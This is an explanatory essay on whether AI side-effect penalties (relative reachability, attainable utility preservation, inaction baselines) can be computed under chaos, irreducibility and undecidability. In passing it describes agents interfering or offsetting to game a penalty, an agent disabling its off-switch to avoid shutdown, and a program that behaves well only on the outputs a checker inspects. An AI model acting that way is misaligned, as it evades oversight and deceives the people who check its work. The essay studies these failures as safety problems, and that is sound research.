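# Can an AI measure its own side effects when consequences cannot be predicted?

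## How a side-effect penalty works, and four ways prediction can fail

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI agent causes but that its task did not require. An agent here is any program that chooses actions to score well on a measure its designers gave it. Designers can usually specify the task, but they cannot list everything the agent should leave alone, because that list has no end. One proposal is to add an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's score whenever it changes the world, or its own abilities, relative to a baseline. The baseline might be how things stood at the start, or how they would have stood had the agent done nothing.

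Such a comparison requires predicting what an action will lead to and what would have happened without it. Some systems are hard to predict even though their laws are very simple, and the reasons are largely unrelated. It is therefore an open question whether an agent can measure its own side effects at all. One view is that the penalty is impossible to compute in principle. Another is that limiting how far ahead the agent looks makes it computable. Some researchers would count only the effects an agent can foresee, and others would measure what the agent can still do afterwards, whatever else has changed in the world.

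### The vase and the omelette

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrate the problem with two household tasks in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In the first, an agent must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, an agent must break eggs to make an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking an egg are equally irreversible, but people want the agent to walk around the vase and break the eggs. A ban on all irreversible actions would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from making the omelette.

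The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from a stream of rewards. At each time step the world is in some state s, a full description of the world at that moment, including where the agent is and whether the vase is whole. The agent picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Most work on side effects also assumes a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

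With a penalty, the agent's reward at each step becomes

r(s, a) − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

where d, the deviation measure, turns the difference between the two states into a number, and β sets how heavily that number weighs against the task. Suppose that finishing either job earns 50 points, that each move costs 1 point, that the detour round the vase takes two extra moves, and that breaking the vase or the eggs gives d = 0.5, charged once. With β = 10 the breakage costs 5 points. That is more than the 2 points for the detour, so the agent walks round, and far less than the 50 points for the omelette, so it breaks the eggs. With β = 1 the vase goes. With β = 200 nobody gets an omelette.

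In this example any β between about 4 and 100 works, but the designer doesn't know that range in advance. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP that the default method is to start with a high β and lower it until the agent begins to act. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that when β is lowered in fixed steps, a single step can take the agent from idle to unsafe.

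Current work uses the same kind of formula. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times an action's rate of harm, relative to a reference action, from the action's expected outcome. One of its examples compares surgery with less invasive treatment. Proposals differ in their choice of baseline and deviation measure, and each choice requires its own predictions.

### Three baselines

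The simplest baseline is the starting state, which requires a record but no forecast. However, the world changes without the agent's help. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi through a restaurant. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent's task has nothing to do with the sushi. But the starting state contains the dish, so eating it counts as a deviation. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which researchers call interference.

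*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined interference exactly. The side-effect term gives the agent a reason to interfere if, when the task reward is removed and only that term counts, any policy scores higher than the baseline policy (doing nothing, for example).

The inaction baseline removes that reason. It is the state the world would now be in had the agent done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. But nobody can observe this state because it never occurs, so the agent has to simulate it over a stretch of time that grows with every step. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment for this simulation and left methods that don't need one to later work.

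The inaction baseline can also lead to offsetting, where the agent undoes what it was rewarded for doing. For example, an agent might be rewarded for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of the belt and break. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent continues to be penalized after the rescue for the vase being intact. Once it has collected its reward, it may do best to put the vase back on the belt.

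*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline starts from the previous state and simulates what the world would look like if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Each action is penalized once, when it happens. After the agent rescues a vase, the rescued vase is part of the next baseline, so there is nothing left to offset. The simulation is also much shorter, since it covers a single step.

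A single step is too short to catch some effects, though. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, breaking is already the default outcome by the time the vase lands, so the agent is never penalized. An inaction rollout fixes this by having the agent simulate what follows if it does nothing further, both from the state after the action and from the baseline state, and compare the two futures. The vase breaks only in the future that begins with the drop, so the agent is penalized for breaking it.

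Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two time steps. The penalty depends on how well the agent could pursue the goal of staying on. If the agent compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, the penalty is only 1, because it could still disable the switch after waiting. If it compares disabling the switch with being off, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their discount factor of 0.996.

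The designer must decide how far each rollout should run. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, the ninth time step in their experiments. This is easy to compute but ignores anything that happens later. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed comparing the futures at every later moment and adding up the results, with weight (1 − γ)γ^k on the moment k steps ahead. At γ = 0.99, half of the total weight falls on the first 69 steps, but the sum has infinitely many terms. Computing it exactly would require predicting the whole future of the world twice, once with the action and once without.

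Even with the rollout, an agent may have no reason to prevent harm from its own earlier action. In the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. Because the rollout includes this, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it plans to close it. Once outside, it compares its next action with standing still beside the open door, which would let the vase break. It has already been penalized, so it gains nothing by closing the door. The group therefore recommended using the inaction baseline from the start of the episode after all, and dealing with the rescued vase by rewarding every state in which the vase is intact.

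Lindner and colleagues still consider offsetting an unsolved problem. Some tasks have no clear finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has an incentive to avoid being switched off. Offsetting is also sometimes desirable, as when the agent closes the door, and sometimes not, as when it puts the vase back on the belt.

Comparing an action's effects with those of doing nothing can mislead when doing nothing is itself harmful. If an agent driving a car does nothing, the car crashes, and almost any side effect looks small next to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues remark that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues add that a rollout in which the agent freezes after one action misrepresents any action that needs a follow-up, such as a jump, because the agent cannot plan its landing.

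Chance adds a further difficulty. Suppose a person walks into the room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions, and should not break the vase on the other nine. It therefore needs to compare the outcome with what would have happened this particular time, rather than with an average over the two cases. The 2020 paper suggests fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, but says it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

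### Measuring the deviation

Most of the deviation measures in use start from reachability, which is how surely and how soon an agent can bring about one state starting from another. For states x and y the definition is

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies π, of E[γᵣ^N]

N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y under the policy π, E is the average over chance events, and γᵣ is a discount factor used only for this purpose. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state that is surely ten steps away has reachability 0.90, one a hundred steps away has 0.37, and one the agent can never get to has 0. If γᵣ = 1, time stops mattering and the formula reduces to

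R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies π, of P(N < ∞)

which is the best available probability of ever arriving. A vase that the agent could glue together in a hundred steps is fully recoverable on this undiscounted version, and a fair way out of reach on the discounted one. Both are predictions. They depend on where every possible policy leads, and the undiscounted version depends on it without any limit of time.

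The crudest way to turn reachability into a penalty is to charge 1 − R(actual state; baseline state), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This has its maximum, 1, as soon as the way back is closed, so one broken vase costs as much as a hundred. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues put in its place, takes all states into account:

d(actual; baseline) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

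|S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state s. For each one the agent asks how much harder it has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Gains count as zero, and the measure is the average loss.

For example, a room with ten places to stand and two vases, each whole or broken, has 40 possible states. An agent can reach all 40 while both vases are whole. In the undiscounted version, breaking one vase puts 20 states permanently out of reach, so d = 0.5, and breaking both puts 30 out of reach, so d = 0.75. The crude measure gives 1 in both cases. To compute these values of d, the agent must know which states it can reach from each state, even in a world with only two breakable objects.

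Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, numbered by i, which can be arbitrary. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward of kind i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that goal alone. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

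where the sum runs over all the auxiliary goals, and the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the task reward, λ has the same role as β, and SCALE(s), usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The comparison with ∅ provides the stepwise inaction baseline. The absolute value bars make the penalty apply equally to gains and losses in ability. Gains matter because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and penalizing only losses would not discourage this. The definition is still in use, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates it in this form.

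AUP relies on prediction through its Q-values. Each Q-value forecasts the best the agent could do from that point on, and the penalty needs two for every auxiliary goal. An agent can learn these values from experience without simulating the world, so they may be rough, but they are still forecasts.

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) list the world model as a separate problem, alongside the baseline and the measure. They argue that an action can change the world in ways nobody could foresee, even if we ignore atoms and look only at larger things.

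### Two small worlds with known laws

When a forecast of the weather or the economy fails, it is hard to say why, because the forecaster may have had the wrong laws, poor data or too little computing time. Cellular automata make it possible to separate these causes. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together by one fixed local rule, and a configuration is the state of every cell at one moment. The rule is fully known and involves no chance, and a computer can store a finite pattern exactly, so if prediction still fails, the reason is not ignorance of the laws.

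Rule 90 is among the simplest cellular automata. It has a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell becomes the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. A single 1 in a row of 0s grows into a pattern of nested triangles.

Such a world has no agent, but we can simulate an action by flipping a cell and treating the untouched run as the inaction baseline. Under Rule 90, the cells that differ between the two runs form a pattern that also follows Rule 90, as if it had started from the flipped cell alone. After n steps, the number of differing cells is 2 raised to the number of 1s in n written in binary. The flip has therefore changed 1,024 cells after 1,023 steps, since 1,023 has ten binary 1s, but only 2 cells one step later. A penalty that counted changed cells at one chosen moment would be 1,024 or 2 depending on which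 of these steps it used, even if the prediction were perfect.

The mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs on an infinite square grid where each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. These rules produce blocks that never change, bars of three cells (blinkers) that flip between vertical and horizontal, and small shapes called gliders that travel across the grid.

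A five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, takes 1,103 steps to settle, by which time it has 116 live cells and has sent off six gliders. If one particular cell is removed at the start, the pattern settles in nine steps, leaving four blinkers. No simple count like the one for Rule 90 gives the difference between these two histories, and people found it by running both patterns.

### Four obstacles

An agent may not know the present state. If it doesn't know whether there is a vase behind a door, it can't predict whether pushing the door will break one. This is ordinary ignorance, which the agent can fix by looking behind the door. The problem does not arise in a cellular automaton with a finite pattern in memory.

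Prediction can fail when a process is chaotic, because tiny differences at the start grow until the outcomes are unrelated. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this when he restarted a computer model of the weather from rounded numbers. The differences between the new run and the old one doubled about every four days, and in the second month the two had nothing in common. At that rate, an error of one part in a thousand swamps the forecast after about 40 days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 40 more days. Quanta Magazine (2025) illustrates this growth with a written-out number, in which uncertainty in the later digits spreads left towards the digits that matter.

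Chaos harms a forecast only when there is an error for it to magnify. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015) illustrates this with a chaotic process that drops the leading binary digit of a number at each step. Anyone who can read more than k digits of the starting number can predict what the process will do k steps later, so over any finite time the unpredictability comes from measuring the starting number imprecisely.

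Chaos causes a second problem for an impact penalty. Lindner and colleagues observe that in a chaotic world almost any action, even an ordinary one like moving, leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have led to. Both inaction baselines then penalize almost every action heavily. Either the agent stops acting, or the designer lowers β so far that the penalty no longer prevents harmful effects. Better measurement makes the problem worse, because an agent with a powerful physics engine detects more of the differences its actions make.

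A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by running it step by step. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) gives an informal definition, that no formula leads directly to step n, and points out a flaw in it. If a method went through n slightly different steps, the process would technically count as reducible, even though the method saved no work. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a stricter definition, first for cellular automata, and proves that if a process meets it, no computation of its nth state is faster than simulating it. The theorem doesn't establish whether a given automaton meets the definition. Rule 90 started from a single 1 has a shortcut, because arithmetic on the binary digits of the step number and the position gives the state of any cell. Computing a cell's state at the millionth step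 therefore takes hardly more work than at the tenth.

In an irreducible world, an agent that wanted exact predictions a thousand steps ahead for five possible actions and for doing nothing would have to run six thousand-step simulations, because no shortcut would give the same results. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) objects that irreducibility depends on the level of description. In a room full of air, for example, the molecules move chaotically, but pressure, volume and temperature follow a simple law. The objection is sound, but that law helps only if the agent's penalty depends on something like the room's pressure, and not if it depends on where a particular molecule ends up.

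Undecidability is an absolute limit on prediction. A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) showed that a particle moving in a three-dimensional potential (a landscape of forces) can be equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Virtually any question about the long-term motion of such systems is undecidable even when the starting conditions are known exactly, so more precise measurement doesn't help as it would with chaos.

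*Biological arrow of time* (2024) mentions a typical question of this kind, whether a trajectory ever enters a certain region. An undiscounted reachability penalty depends on much the same question, where the region might be all states in which the vase is whole. The Game of Life has the property too. Gliders can carry signals and people have built working computers out of them, so no program can determine, for every starting pattern and every target pattern, whether the target will ever appear. Running the pattern will eventually confirm a "yes", but the run may go on forever if the answer is "no".

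### Defined, computable, and computable in time

It is easy to slide from "nobody can predict this" to "the penalty makes no sense", and the slide runs together three different questions.

The penalty is defined if its formula, the laws of the world and the world's present state together fix exactly one number. That number still exists under chaos or uncertainty about the present, but the agent lacks the data to find it. Undecidability doesn't make the penalty undefined either, because a given pattern in Life either appears at some point or never does, whether or not anyone can find out. The penalty can be undefined when parts of its formula are not well defined. Krakovna told AXRP that doing nothing is not well defined in the real world, and where that is so, neither is the baseline. Relative reachability divides by the number of states, which is infinite on Life's infinite grid, so the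 average has no value there until someone restricts the states or gives them weights.

If a penalty is undecidable, no program can compute it correctly in every case, even though it may always have a definite value. Whether it is undecidable depends on details of the formula that look minor, such as whether a rollout stops after a thousand steps or runs forever.

Prediction can also fail because the agent has to act before the computation finishes. Irreducibility can cause this, and so can a large number of states. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues wrote that exact relative reachability was not tractable beyond gridworlds, toy environments of a few squares, because it requires the reachability of every state from every other. In 2020 the exact version of the related future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. These worlds had many states, though none was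 chaotic or undecidable. The number of states grows quickly with the size of the world. A ten-by-ten grid of cells, each live or dead, has about 10^30 configurations, and the table of reachabilities would need an entry for every pair.

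## The case that the penalty asks for what no computation can give

A sceptic can argue that the agent could not calculate its penalty even with a perfect record of the present and an arbitrarily fast computer. The sceptic has to assume only a world in which a simple action can start a long computation, and such a world can be built in the Game of Life.

### A button that starts a program

*Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of how hard games and puzzles are to solve, mentions a Turing machine that Paul Rendell built from Life patterns. We can load such a machine with a program, leave it idle on an otherwise empty grid, and place a block some way off. A block is a two-by-two square of live cells that stays the same forever if nothing hits it. The agent sits outside the grid and can either do nothing or press a button that adds a glider to start the machine. If the program ever halts,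 the machine sends a second glider towards the block, aimed so that the collision destroys both.

The block plays the role of the vase. Let the deviation measure d be 1 if the block is missing from the actual world but present in the baseline, and 0 otherwise. In the baseline the agent does nothing, so the machine stays idle and the block survives. Suppose the penalty has no time limit and is 1 point if the block ever goes missing. The penalty for pressing the button is then 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever.

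Suppose someone had a method that computed this penalty correctly in every case. To learn whether a given program halts, they could translate it into a Life pattern by a fixed recipe, attach the button and the block, and compute the penalty. The penalty would be 1 if the program halts and 0 if it never does. The method would then solve the halting problem, which is undecidable, so no method can compute the penalty for all such buttons.

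The argument is weaker against the discounted rollout that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. That rollout gives later moments less weight, so a block that disappears at step T adds only γ^T to the penalty. An agent that simulates N steps and still sees the block knows that the rest of the penalty is at most γ^N, so it can compute the penalty as precisely as it likes, though it can't always tell a penalty of exactly zero from a very small one. At γ = 0.996, a program that halts after a million steps adds less than 10^−1,700, and no designer would care about the difference between that and zero. The sceptic can reply that a vase broken in a million steps is just as broken as one broken now, so the discount makes the penalty computable only by treating late damage as almost nothing.

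### What the agent is able to repair

Reachability penalties depend on what the agent could still bring about, so its own abilities now matter. Suppose we group the button world's states by whether the block is present or missing, and compute relative reachability along an inaction rollout, without discounting reachability itself. Pressing the button then incurs no penalty until the program halts, because the block is still there. After it halts, the penalty depends on whether the agent can build a new block.

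If the agent can't build a new block, the reachability of "block present" falls from 1 to 0 when the program halts, and the average loss over the two kinds of state is 0.5. The penalty is then positive exactly when the program halts, and the proof works as before. If the agent can build a new block, the reachability stays at 1 and the penalty is 0 whether the program halts or not, so a method that always returns 0 would be correct. Discounted reachability falls between these cases. A repair that takes ten steps leaves reachability at 0.90 when γᵣ = 0.99, which gives a loss of 0.05, so computing the penalty still requires solving the halting problem even when the block can be replaced.

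For AUP, the sceptic must also assume that the agent cannot protect the block, not just that it cannot repair it. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the block exists. Doing nothing is worth 1/(1 − γ) on this goal. If the program halts at step T and the agent can do nothing about it, pressing the button is worth (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), and the penalty is the difference, γ^T/(1 − γ). But AUP's Q-values are calculated as if the agent pursues the goal optimally after its first action, so an agent that could stop the second glider on its way would lose little or nothing by pressing the button.

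In some worlds, the condition about repair holds everywhere. Griffeath and Moore, in *Life Without Death is P-complete*, studied a relative of Life in which a cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive and never dies afterwards. An agent that had to act through this rule could never clear a cell. They proved that the long-term behaviour of patterns on a repeating background is undecidable under this rule. In a kitchen, by contrast, an agent may be able to replace a broken vase, and then the undiscounted penalty for breaking it carries no information about any program.

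### No quicker way than running it

Undecidability arises only when time is unlimited, and the button world also requires unlimited space. It is fair to object that no real agent has either. The sceptic's next argument, computational irreducibility, applies to forecasts of a fixed length.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram gave the idea its best-known form in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). He argues that a predictor is itself a physical system, so it can get ahead of another system only by computing in a more powerful way. But if the other system can act as a general-purpose computer, nothing is more powerful, so no general shortcut exists. Wolfram proposes as a thesis that such systems are common in nature, though he concedes that the known ways of making computers out of gases or chemical reactions are arcane. He also allows that simpler computations may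 answer some questions about an irreducible system.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram distinguishes irreducibility from chaos by arguing that even a forecaster who knows the rules and the complete initial conditions may have no shortcut. On the book's website, Wolfram Science, he makes the very broad claim that repetitive and nested behaviour always has a shortcut and practically all other behaviour has none. This claim rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a conjecture about nature, not a theorem.

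If he is right, an agent cannot compute an exact penalty faster than events unfold, because it is part of the world it is trying to predict and its computer runs on the same physics. Simulating in full detail the consequences of pushing a door would take much longer than the door takes to open.

Complexity theory has proofs of a similar but narrower claim. Rule 110, like Rule 90, is a cellular automaton on a row of cells. A cell is 1 at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless it and both its neighbours are all 1. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) proves that predicting t steps of this rule is P-complete.

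P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps no larger than some fixed power of the length of the input. Plain simulation puts Rule 110 in this class. One cell's state after t steps depends on t² updates of single cells, which is 1,048,576 updates for t = 1,024. (For this purpose t counts towards the length of the input as t strokes, and not as the few digits it takes to write the number down.)

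NC is the class of problems in P that many processors working in parallel can solve in time no larger than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. The number of processors can be no larger than a fixed power of the input's length. For an input of a million symbols, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square is 400, so a parallel method might need hundreds of rounds instead of a million.

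A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P translates into it by a quick procedure. Neary and Woods provided this translation for Rule 110 by showing that it can imitate any Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown. Earlier constructions were exponentially slower. If Rule 110 had a fast parallel method, every problem in P would have one too, and P would equal NC. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), a survey, describes P = NC as "widely believed to be false", though nobody has proved this.

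The theorem is therefore weaker than the slogan "no shortcut". It rules out only the enormous speed-ups that define NC, and only if P ≠ NC, which is unproved. It doesn't establish the claim in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper that cites Rule 110 to argue that computing a cell's state requires simulating each step in sequence. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* is more careful, calling P-complete problems "the most likely to be inherently sequential". For lattice gases, which are cellular automata that model fluids, *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* estimates that predicting t steps in parallel takes at least about the square root of t, under a further unproved assumption. A method that predicts a million steps in about a thousand therefore remains possible.

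The theorem is also about the worst case. The proof for Rule 110 uses specially designed starting rows, with one fixed word repeated forever to the left of the input and another to the right. An agent might find an arbitrary row easy to predict.

Rule 90 shows how much a small change of rule can matter. Write x for looking one cell to the left and y for looking one cell to the right. One step of Rule 90 is x + y, with the sum taken modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Two steps are

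(x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² = x² + y²

The middle term drops out because it counts the same cell twice. After two steps, each cell is therefore the exclusive-or of the cells two places to its left and right. Each further squaring doubles both the number of steps and the distance, so ten squarings in total give 1,024 of each. For any starting row, a cell's state after 1,024 steps is the exclusive-or of the starting states of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right. This formula gives the answer in one update, whereas step-by-step simulation needs 524,800.

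An agent in a Rule 90 world could compute an exact penalty for that moment with almost no computation. No comparable formula is known for a Rule 110 world, although it has the same row of cells and the same neighbours. A rule that looks simple can also be hard to predict. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) concerns majority rules in which a cell that has switched on stays on. Prediction is easy to parallelize in one dimension, but it becomes P-complete when one such rule acts along both the rows and the columns of a two-dimensional grid.

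Reachability in Life appears to be harder still. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory no larger than some fixed power of the input's length, however long the computation takes. It contains all of P, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in PSPACE. In *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, Salo and Törmä (2022) proved that, given two patterns that fill the same finite region of the grid, it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether the rest of the grid can be filled in so that the first pattern turns into the second after some number of steps.

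This resembles the question an agent must answer to compute a reachability penalty. The agent here would be unusually powerful because it could arrange everything outside the region, but it could do so only once and could not act afterward. Salo and Törmä also removed a weakness of the button world, which is that the usual computers in Life work only if the rest of the grid is empty or does not interfere. Their method uses patterns that force a computation to have taken place inside a finite region, given the region's final state, even if an adversary fills in everything around it.

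PSPACE-hardness is a lower bound, so the problem may be harder than that. If P ≠ PSPACE, which is also unproved, it implies that no method is always fast. The difficulty remains in a finite world. In a grid of N cells, a pattern must start repeating within 2^N steps, so its fate is decidable. But Wolfram noted in 1985 that for a rule capable of universal computation, working out that fate is PSPACE-complete, meaning both in PSPACE and PSPACE-hard. An answer that takes 2^100 steps is of little use to a designer with a deadline.

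### Errors that add up

Most AI systems learn to predict the world rather than simulate it exactly, but learning may not find shortcuts that mathematicians have missed. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram tested this on a cellular automaton whose behaviour is partly simple and partly complicated. He trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, and had it continue given patterns. The network was usually right where the behaviour was simple. Elsewhere it often got the general look right but the details wrong, and its predictions got worse after the first small error. This is the kind of failure that worries critics of impact penalties, though the network was small by current standards and one experiment can't show that a larger one would also fail.

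Schimpf and Fluri make the most direct attack on current methods in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, which they wrote during AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. They argue that almost every real system is only partly observable, and that physics limits how well anyone can measure it. The agent's picture of the present is therefore slightly wrong, and the error grows as the agent simulates further ahead. They conclude that these simulations, called rollouts, are "impossible to compute properly".

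They apply this to relative reachability, to AUP and to the future-task method, which rewards an agent for staying able to do possible later tasks. The future-task method is affected most because it uses the inaction baseline, so it must simulate the agent doing nothing for the whole episode, while the stepwise forms of the other two methods start again at each step.

Suppose errors grow as they did in Lorenz's weather model, with each step counting as one day. An error of one part in a thousand grows to about half of one percent in a nine-step rollout like the one Turner and colleagues used, but it overwhelms a 40-step simulation. The stepwise agent also observes the world again before each new rollout, while the future-task agent has nothing it can use to correct its idle history.

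Schimpf and Fluri say they ran no experiments and offer only arguments and intuition. Their conclusion depends on what "properly" means. If it means predicting the exact future state, they are right about any chaotic system. But errors don't grow in every system. A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom wherever it starts, so an agent that misjudges the starting point by a centimetre still correctly predicts where it will stop. And a penalty that depends only on whether the vase is whole can be right even when most of the simulated room is wrong. Their argument holds only when errors grow and affect the features the penalty measures, and they don't show how often both happen.

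They allow that AUP may cope with partial observation, as long as the agent can learn to estimate its Q-values. They object separately that an agent has to explore before its estimates are any good, and if it explores in the real world, it can do damage before it can measure it.

### Theorems about harm

Wolfram concludes from irreducibility that with any system of constraints on AIs, "there will always be an unexpected consequence". He says this in an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, which the forum post *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* reproduces in part. His example is letting a language model run code on his computer. He would want some constraint on it, but, as in the omelette problem, a model that could not modify any file could not do much of what he wanted.

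One commenter on the post replied that engineers and social scientists also face countless variables, yet still estimate which option is likely to turn out better. This is a good reply, because even if irreducibility guarantees surprises, they need not be harmful, large, or of the kind the penalty was meant to catch. An agent can foresee that a dropped vase will break even though nobody could predict where every fragment will land.

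*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will harm humans. The paper defines a function Harm(R, D), which is true if running the program R on the input D harms humans. It then describes a program, HaltHarm, that takes a Turing machine T and an input I. HaltHarm runs T on I, which is assumed to harm no one, and if T halts, it runs a routine that harms humans. An algorithm that computed Harm in every case would therefore decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The harmful routine has the same role as the glider that destroys the block.

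To extend this argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They concede that approximate answers are possible, with an error rate that may be very small but never zero. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that a result about arbitrary programs need not apply to any particular program.

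Formally, the theorem is about checking programs before they run. Whether it applies to side effects depends on the action. If the action is to run a program, its effects include everything the program does, so an agent that could always measure them could also compute Harm. Pressing the button in Life is an action of this kind. A more ordinary example is a software agent running a script it has downloaded. The theorem doesn't apply to carrying a vase across a room unless something in the room can compute and what happens to the vase depends on the result.

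Several newer papers make broader claims with weaker support. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) argue that full alignment with human values is mathematically impossible for any AI capable of universal computation. They start from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They infer that an AI will run into such statements and have to use heuristics with unpredictable results. Gödel's theorem guarantees that the statements exist, but it gives no reason to think that an agent fetching coffee will ever need one. Their claim is also about what the AI will decide to do, whereas an impact penalty concerns the effects of a particular action.

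Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that for any truly autonomous system some questions about its future behaviour are undecidable. This too is about predicting the agent, and an inaction rollout avoids the problem because it assumes that the agent does nothing more after its action. The paper's definition of irreducibility is also flawed. It requires the shortest program that computes the outcome from the input to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program computes the outcome, and its length doesn't grow with the number of steps, so no long deterministic process can meet the definition.

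The most careful of the recent papers is Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). It relies on Rice's theorem, which generalizes the halting problem: no method can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no method can tell in general whether a self-modifying system will still be safe after its next change. Both results are about certifying programs. He grants that exhaustive search can decide a safety property of one fixed, finite system, though the search may be hopelessly long. The same applies to measuring one action's effects over a limited time in one finite world.

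One of his theorems does apply to measurement. If a checker passes a program whenever a finite set of its outputs are all correct, someone who knows which outputs it will inspect can write a program that behaves well on exactly those and badly on all the rest. A rollout has the same weakness. If the agent simulates H steps after pressing the button, the penalty is 0 for a machine that waits until after those steps to release its glider, even though the machine still destroys the block. Designing such a machine requires knowing H, but a rollout can also miss damage that nobody designed to evade it, such as when a vase is dropped from a window so high that it is still falling when the rollout ends.

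## The case that the penalty is well defined and a bounded horizon makes it computable

The sceptic's proof shows a limit on what an agent can compute, but the penalty for pressing the button is still a definite 1 or 0. A defender of impact penalties can therefore accept the sceptic's theorems and argue that an agent needs only an approximate penalty for each action it is considering, and can get one by limiting how far ahead it looks.

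### Definite numbers that no program can compute

Many mathematical quantities are well defined but uncomputable. Kari's lecture notes *Cellular Automata* (2026) give the busy beaver function as an example. Its value for n is the length of the longest run of any Turing machine with n working states and two tape symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. There are finitely many such machines, so a longest run exists. It lasts 6 steps for two states, 21 for three, 107 for four and 47,176,870 for five. For six states, mathematicians have only a lower bound, which is so large that writing it down takes towers of exponents. Kari shows that the function grows faster than any function a program can compute, even though each of its values is a whole number.

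### Averages over infinitely many states

Relative reachability, by contrast, is undefined on Life's grid, because it is an average over infinitely many states. Listing the states, averaging over the first N and letting N grow does not solve this. An infinite grid has uncountably many configurations, so no list contains them all. Configurations with finitely many live cells can be listed, but then the limit depends on their order. Suppose an action makes infinitely many of these unreachable and leaves infinitely many others reachable. The average loss is 0.5 if the list alternates between lost and reachable configurations, but 0.1 if the same configurations are reordered so that nine reachable ones appear for every lost one.

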